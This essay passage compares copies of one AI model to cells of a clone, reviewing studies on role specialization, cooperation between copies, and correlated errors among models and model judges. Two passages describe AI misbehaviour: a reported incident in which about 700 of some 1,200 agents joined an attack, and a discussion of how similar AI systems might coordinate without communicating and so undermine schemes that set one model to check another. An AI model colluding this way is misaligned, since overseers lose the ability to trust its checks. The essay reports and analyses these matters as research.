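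The second experiment kept the kitchen the same size and gave a cleaner result. The correlation was −0.67, and the classifier was right in 91 percent of test cases, although the published scores are consistent with a test set of only 11. Specialization averaged 0.68 for pairs with one pot and 0.28 for pairs with two. It rose to 0.75 when a long divider crowded the agents together, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 on the other floor plans. This is good evidence that crowding leads these agents to take separate roles.

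The third experiment shows that agents can specialize even when specializing isn't the best strategy. The researchers enlarged one kitchen in steps by adding empty space, which left the best strategy unchanged. For three-onion soup, that strategy was for both agents to do everything. In the smallest kitchen, the pairs averaged 0.31 on specialization and scored 13.7 points. In the largest, they averaged 0.75 and scored 6.7. The extra space made learning harder by adding possible situations, and the pairs settled for lower-scoring specialist strategies because learning a few steps well is easier than learning all of them.

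Mieczkowski and colleagues write that specialization also grew when the agents couldn't enter the added space. Their statistics don't support this, since the correlation between kitchen size and specialization in that condition was −0.04 for three-onion soup. Scores did fall about as much there as in the other condition. Language models have far more general knowledge than these networks had, so the bias may be weaker in them, but a team whose members have settled into roles hasn't necessarily found the best arrangement.

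### Settling who does what

If copies do need to split up the work, their sameness becomes a problem. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it can either take the most probable token each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. If it always takes the most probable one, copies with the same input produce nearly the same text. Yang and colleagues ran two team setups this way that were identical up to the judge's first verdict, and that verdict was the same on 1,496 of 1,598 problems (94 percent). Small variations on a shared server caused the differences. Verdicts were compared only as right or wrong, so two different wrong answers would count as agreement.

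Suppose ten copies have to choose among ten jobs that each need one worker. If all ten choose the same job, nine jobs go undone. If each copy chooses at random with equal chances, each job has a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of going undone, so an average of about 3.5 jobs do. Real copies that choose at random probably fall between these two cases, because they tend to favor the same jobs. For example, if each copy has a 60 percent chance of picking the first job and an equal chance of picking each of the others, an average of 5.7 jobs go undone.

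Numbering the copies can get them to do different work if each copy also has a rule for using its number. In the teams from which Yang and colleagues removed roles, each of the three agents could see whether it was first, second or third in line. They still did the same work in most cases, because the instructions didn't assign a job to each number and asked every agent for its current best answer.

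Copies can also divide the work by claiming jobs on a shared list, which resembles the signal a developing heterocyst uses to stop its neighbors from becoming heterocysts. Copies that read the list at the same moment would see the same open jobs and might all claim the same one, just as two cells with exactly equal Delta never diverge in the equations. The software therefore has to handle claims one at a time.

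Coordination by conversation takes far more computing. Orogat and colleagues had agents running the same model choose groups so that no agent shared a group with a neighbor, which is a simple version of dividing roles. Agents could message only their neighbors. On one type of network, teams of 100 agents reached a success rate of 0.98 but needed 15 rounds of messages and 10.4 million tokens. That is about 104,000 tokens per agent, compared with 31,000 in a team of four.

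More contact didn't always come with better results. When 50 agents had to pair off, their success rate was 0.68 on one sparse network and 0.24 when every agent could message every other. The fully connected agents had only 3 rounds of messages instead of 11, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contact.

Assigning roles in advance avoids this overhead. In the trip-planning example, a workflow the developer laid out in advance used 138 input tokens, while agents that delegated to each other according to their roles used 2,677 for the same request. Copies of a model can usually get their roles from an outside planner, and then they need to exchange very little. Cells get no such outside instructions, apart from cues like those a fruit fly mother leaves in the egg.

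### Five findings about roles

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about whether roles help AI agents. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (*AGENTGROUPCHAT-V2*, 2025) found that teams with distinct roles improve as agents join. Orogat and colleagues found that a written procedure can have a large effect but a job title has none. Yang and colleagues found that roles keep agents from duplicating each other's work but don't improve the team's first answer. Li (*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, 2026) reported that identical learners drift into different niches. Ji, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, 2026) reported that roles become fixed.

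| Study | Agents | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 2 to 5 agents on Qwen2.5-72B | Distinct job descriptions or one shared description, on 100 hard math problems | From 2 to 5 agents, accuracy rose from 32.5 to 53.5 percent with distinct roles and fell from 34.5 to 31.5 percent with a shared one |
| Orogat and colleagues | One agent on GPT-4o-mini | Job titles, a written expert procedure or a data tool, on five prediction tasks | On the Yelp task, F1 was 42 with or without a title and 96 to 100 with the procedure |
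| Yang and colleagues | 3 agents on gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b or Llama-3.3-70B | Role instructions or none, on up to 1,600 math problems | All three agents gave their own answer in 0 to 12 percent of first cycles with roles and 88 to 97 percent without |
| Li | 8 simple statistical learners | Competition with or without a bonus for keeping to a niche | Specialization index of 0.33 from competition alone, 0.75 with the bonus and 0.13 for random choice |
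| Ji and colleagues | 18 agents on DeepSeek-V3 | Equal or complementary skills, over 30 rounds | "Lock-in" score of 0.972 with equal skills and 0.985 with complementary ones |

F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

Much of the disagreement comes from what the word "role" covers. The titles that Orogat and colleagues tested, such as "data scientist" and "engineer", gave the agent no information about how to do the job. The expert procedure did, and it worked about as well without a title, raising F1 on the Yelp task from 42 to 96. However, it left the error unchanged on one of the five tasks, which was to predict a number. The data tool, which summarized the dataset without suggesting a method, raised F1 on another task from 37 to as much as 79 but barely changed the Yelp score. The researchers ran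 each setting once, and perfect scores are unusual on real data, so the direction of the Yelp result is more reliable than its size.

The roles in the study by Gu and colleagues were closer to procedures. One agent looked for calculation mistakes and flawed reasoning, another built step-by-step deductions, and others extracted the key information, calculated, or checked the final answer. These five agents therefore had different things to do, while five agents told only that they were math experts tended to repeat one another. The drop from 34.5 to 31.5 percent in the shared-role teams amounts to three problems in a hundred and could be chance. The paper also gives the same two figures for the effect of longer discussions, so one pair may be a mistake.

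The improvement with distinct roles is much larger, but it started from a low score. A single copy of the same model, prompted to reason step by step, solved 48 percent of all the problems at this difficulty level. On the sample of 100, the two-agent teams did much worse than that, with or without distinct roles, and the five-specialist teams did slightly better. Some of the gain from adding specialists may therefore only make up for harm that group discussion caused. If the agents joined in the order in which the paper lists them, the two-agent teams also had no agent assigned to calculate.

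Yang and colleagues kept the number of agents and model calls the same and changed only the instructions. In teams with roles, a Planner broke the problem down, an Executor carried out the plan, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer to the judge. Without roles, each agent usually solved the whole problem again. First answers were equally accurate with and without roles for two of the models, and 5 points better without roles for gpt-oss-120b. They suggest, but didn't test, that extra solutions gave this model more chances to be right. Redundant work by copies is less useful than it looks because they tend to make the same mistakes, but here it did no worse than divided work.

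The difference appeared after a wrong first answer. The gemma-4-31B team with roles corrected 22 percent of its failures, and the team without roles corrected 61 percent. The Reviewer's right to withhold an answer caused more of this gap than the division of labor did. On problems that began with a wrong answer, the team with roles submitted 1.3 times on average, compared with 3.2 for the other team, and so received fewer verdicts and hints. When the researchers kept the roles but submitted an answer in every cycle, whether or not the Reviewer approved, the correction rate on 400 problems rose from 20 to 61 percent. They ran this test once, with one model. The test also relied on a judge that knows the right answer, and a strict Reviewer might be useful where checking an answer takes a lot of resources or is unreliable.

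The same study shows how easily an experiment can mistake the effect of feedback for the effect of roles. The team without roles corrected only 5 percent of its failures when it received no verdicts or hints. If an experimenter had deleted the role instructions and with them the place where agents received feedback, they would have concluded that roles were valuable.

Forcing the roles had a drawback also seen in rigid castes. The Planner had to use an output form with no field for an answer, and no Planner gave one. But 8 to 17 percent of runs never finished because the agents kept breaking the required message format. Accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +1.8 points. A model that judged a sample of the runs still found no real division of labor in 7 to 19 percent of first cycles, since a Planner can do all the work without stating the result.

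The last two studies in the table test whether identical agents take on roles by themselves. In Li's study, each learner keeps its own estimate of how well five forecasting methods work in different conditions, such as rising and falling prices. In each round, only the learner with the best forecast updates its estimates, which strengthens its preference for the conditions in which it has won. This kind of positive feedback can also make identical ants or cells become different, but it requires a record that carries over between rounds. Copies that start each job with an empty working memory would have nothing to reinforce. Competition also mattered. Under three standard methods of training agents as a group, the index averaged no more than 0.17 in four of the six domains.

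Li also found that groups of these specialists forecast 26.5 percent better than groups in which every learner used the single best method. Li did not compare the specialists with a single forecaster that used the best method for each condition, and lists this as a limitation. That comparison matters for copies because such a forecaster might do as well as the specialists or better, and every copy could be given a written instruction to work that way.

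In Ji and colleagues' simulated village, two families and six unattached people produced three kinds of goods. The study's lock-in score measures how well an agent's skills match its preferences, not how firmly the agent keeps its role. An agent with equal skill at all three jobs scores 1 if it wants all three goods equally and 0.58 if it wants only one, so equally skilled agents can score high without specializing. A simplified version of the agents, without the social reasoning that the researchers had designed, scored 0.979. The check with a second model is also doubtful, because the paper reports identical values for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in most rows of one comparison. To find out whether roles last, the researchers would have to compare each agent's work from one round to the next, as Ulrich and colleagues did with the daily ranks of their ants.

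## Shared weights compared with shared genes

Copies of a model share their weights as completely as the cells of a clone share their genes, but that is not enough reason to expect them to cooperate as cells do. Under Hamilton's rule, shared genes only make it easier for helping to evolve. A liver cell works for the body because bodies with genes that made liver cells do so left more offspring, and eggs and sperm passed those genes on.

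Unlike genes, weights are set by a developer, who adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and then until it follows instructions and gives answers that score highly. Developers have mostly scored one answer or one finished task at a time, rather than how well many copies do together. Whoever runs an instance then tells it what to do, and two people can give two copies opposite instructions.

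Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle, the seller would accept as little as $60, and each has an instance of the same model do the bargaining. Any price in between leaves the two people $40 better off in total. One instance is instructed to get a low price and the other a high one, so they work against each other. If they were cells serving one body, the price wouldn't matter. The conflict comes entirely from the instructions. It isn't genetic in Bourke's sense, because the price doesn't change how many copies of the weights are made.

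| | Cells of a clone | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| What all units share | Genome | Weights |
| What sets a unit's aim | Genes that selection favored in whole bodies | Training, then the instructions for that instance |
| What happens to a change in one unit | A mutation passes to its daughter cells | Its working memory disappears unless someone saves it |
| What founds the next generation | A germ cell | A stored file that the developer chooses |

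Copies of an AI model can't give rise to cheating lineages, as cells can, because their work doesn't alter the weights. An instance can still misbehave during its own run, for example if it reads a web page containing planted instructions. Agents in the same evaluation can also behave differently. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack in July.

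Training one set of weights on the results of a team of copies would be the closest equivalent of selection on whole clones. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes this as a way to make a small model "a good colleague rather than a good soloist" but leaves it for future work. Copies trained this way would have a history more like that of cells, which would strengthen the analogy with genes.

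### Where one AI individual ends

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a clone of quaking aspen in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the others standing, so each tree is in one sense an individual. But by some estimates Pando is the largest organism on Earth, at 6,600 tons. Kulveit asks whether a cutting planted somewhere else would still be part of Pando, and whether a branch grafted on from a different aspen would become part of it.

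Kulveit argues that the boundaries of an AI individual are at least as unclear. The individual could be one conversation, every conversation that runs on the same weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character from version to version. The same weights can also produce different characters, such as a polite assistant or a sneaky one, and a developer could probably recreate a character by training a different model on enough examples of it.

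The meaning of cooperation depends on what counts as the individual. If the individual is the model, the two bargaining instances are a single party arguing with itself. If it is the conversation, they are separate parties with a common origin, more like siblings who work for rival firms than like cells in a body.

Philosophers haven't settled on a boundary either. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a debate over whether a candidate AI mind is a stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active, or all such stretches across one model's conversations. Both views require personas to be distinct and stable enough to count. The paper questions whether the everyday idea of an AI corresponds to anything so technical. It also discusses experiments on whether models can adopt different ideas of what they are, such as the weights, one instance or the whole collective, and whether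 this changes how they act. It notes that adopting a boundary doesn't make it the true one. For predicting cooperation, though, how a boundary affects behavior matters more than whether it is true.

### Copies that predict one another

Some AI safety plans set AI systems against one another, for example by having one check another's work. Kulveit warns that these plans depend on the systems being separate players, and illustrates this with the example of trying to make your two hands fence with toothpicks. A real fight is hard to produce because one brain controls both hands and each side knows too much about the other.

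His case for cooperation between similar AIs relies on prediction. Suppose one system predicts how another with the same design and training will act. Under evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, the first system should count that prediction as evidence about its own action. The two could then coordinate without communicating.

A standard prisoner's dilemma shows how similar they would have to be. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If the two make the same choice with probability *q*, a player who cooperates can expect 3*q* points, and one who defects can expect

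*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*.

Cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). Copies with the same input could easily pass that threshold, but copies with opposing instructions might not, because instructions are part of the input. The argument also depends on a disputed decision theory. Under the rival causal decision theory, defecting is better, because only the effects of a choice count and one player's choice can't change the other's.

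A reply to the essay, which the AI model Claude wrote from a commenter's notes, gives a different reason to expect cooperation. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the brain's halves in split-brain patients, yet the halves still largely cooperate, perhaps because they developed together. A model that learned to give subtasks to instances of itself might likewise form a habit of acting as part of a larger whole, and keep it even when someone sets the instances against each other. This is the same idea as training on a team's results, so it applies only to models trained that way.

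Another commenter points out that the parts of an AI application can run on different models with different characters and leave notes for each other, which resembles an organization more than an organism. An organization seems the better comparison for most present uses. Its members cooperate because of their instructions and incentives, and the same person could work for a competitor.

Kulveit's essay offers analogies and fictional stories, not measurements, though he guesses that some of the abilities in the stories could already be tested. He also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI has stable, human-like goals.

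### Copies that make the same mistakes

There is much better evidence that models share faults. Kulveit notes that most leading models are vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Clonal crops have a similar weakness. In the first half of the twentieth century, the banana export trade depended on the Gros Michel, which growers propagate from shoots. A soil fungus that could kill one plant could kill them all, and by the 1960s growers had largely replaced the variety.

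Shared faults reduce the benefit of asking several copies and taking a vote. If nine voters are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 percent of the time. A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

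where *n* is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, one voter's mistakes say nothing about another's, and when it is 1, they always err on the same questions. However many voters there are, the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main set of 1,000 items, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and about 94 percent in a simulation of independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than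 one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements with most people. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, on a task with clearer right answers.

Kohli's panel consisted of different models, while Ferreira measured copies of one model, using the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen2.5. Ferreira calls each unit a cognitive cell, a small model with fixed weights, limited memory and a way to exchange messages. The idea is to keep the unit constant and find out what changes when researchers add or connect more of them. When the copies always took the most probable token, the correlation between them was 1.00. With some randomness in the choice of token, it was 0.58 for the smaller model on arithmetic and 0.92 for the larger one.

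| Voters | Error correlation | Effective votes from 3 | From 9 | From 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voters | 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| Kohli's different models | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Ferreira's smaller model, copies | 0.58 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Ferreira's larger model, copies | 0.92 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Copies without randomness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ferreira compares copies to voltmeters from one factory. Averaging many readings removes random noise but leaves any calibration error that all the instruments share. Likewise, voting among copies can correct one copy's chance error, but not a false belief that the weights contain.

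When Ferreira raised the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely, the correlation between the copies' errors in one test fell from 0.82 to 0.37. At the highest temperature, single copies were right 47 percent of the time, but a vote among many copies was right 63 percent of the time. The wrong answers were scattered over many numbers, so the right one could win with less than half the votes. The formula for effective votes does not account for this, and Ferreira treats predictions based on it as a lower bound for questions with many possible answers.

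Letting the copies exchange messages didn't improve accuracy in a test on 60 arithmetic problems. Sixteen separate votes gave the right answer 52 percent of the time, while three ways of exchanging messages, including a debate, each gave 50 percent for the same amount of computing. The test was too small to rule out a gain of up to 7 points or a loss of up to 10 from exchanging messages.

Communication could matter more when no copy can hold all the evidence. Ferreira tested how well a copy passes on several facts at once. The smaller model's accuracy fell below half at about three facts, while the larger model's stayed above half with ten. But the larger model still didn't reliably solve problems whose evidence was spread across several copies, because errors built up over repeated messages.

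Ferreira also proposes that copies with identical weights can develop stable roles simply because their memories come to differ, provided there are enough copies and the task demands it. These roles should make the group perform better than an equally large group without them. Ravary and colleagues found something similar in clonal raider ants, where success or failure at foraging was enough to separate foragers from nurses. Ferreira reports no test of the hypothesis.

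### Better models, more similar errors

Ferreira's larger model was better at arithmetic than the smaller one, but its copies were more redundant. Studies of different models find a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even from different companies.

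Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the real figure is 91 percent, it is halfway between chance and perfect overlap, and the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the study compared only models from different developers. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

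Similar errors also make one model a poor judge of another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer tends to mark it correct. Copies of one model make the most similar errors, so a copy reviewing another's work is better suited to catching random slips than errors that come from the weights.

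Voting can even do worse than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Unlike voting, though, finding the best model requires a set of questions with known answers.

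### Whether different roles make errors less alike

Different instructions make copies act differently, but they don't necessarily make their errors independent. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the labels, the panel was still equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that number to 1.9. Kohli didn't test personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person.

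*SynthAVE* (2026) reports on a panel of 21 judges that differed in model or prompt. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a judge with a new prompt helped little compared with adding one from a new model family.

Personas seem to help a little more. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas on judging how similar stories are. Errors had a correlation of 0.39 among the more distinctive personas and 0.46 among the others. By the formula, the lower correlation raises the most votes a panel could be worth from 2.2 to 2.6. But the distinctive personas were individually less accurate, and the two sets' majority votes were about equally accurate, at 75.3 and 76.0 percent.

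*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) gives more support for assigning roles. Agents with varied personas gave less similar outputs and succeeded more often than agents that shared one persona. Outputs still became more redundant as teams grew, at every level of diversity. The study measured how similar the outputs were, not whether the agents made the same mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence on correlated errors.

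Giving copies different roles probably reduces the correlation somewhat but leaves most of it in place. A role can change which part of a problem a copy looks at, but it can't supply a fact that the weights lack or remove a false one. Giving copies different documents or tools should reduce the correlation more, because it changes the information available to them, though none of these studies tested this.

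Conversation can also reduce the differences that roles create. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents with different personas, often running on the same base model, scored the same items over five rounds. In most settings, the variance between the agents' scores fell by at least half. The scores also drifted toward the extremes, and the agents changed them less with each round. If an operator wants independent judgments from copies with different roles, it is safer to collect their answers before they read one another's.
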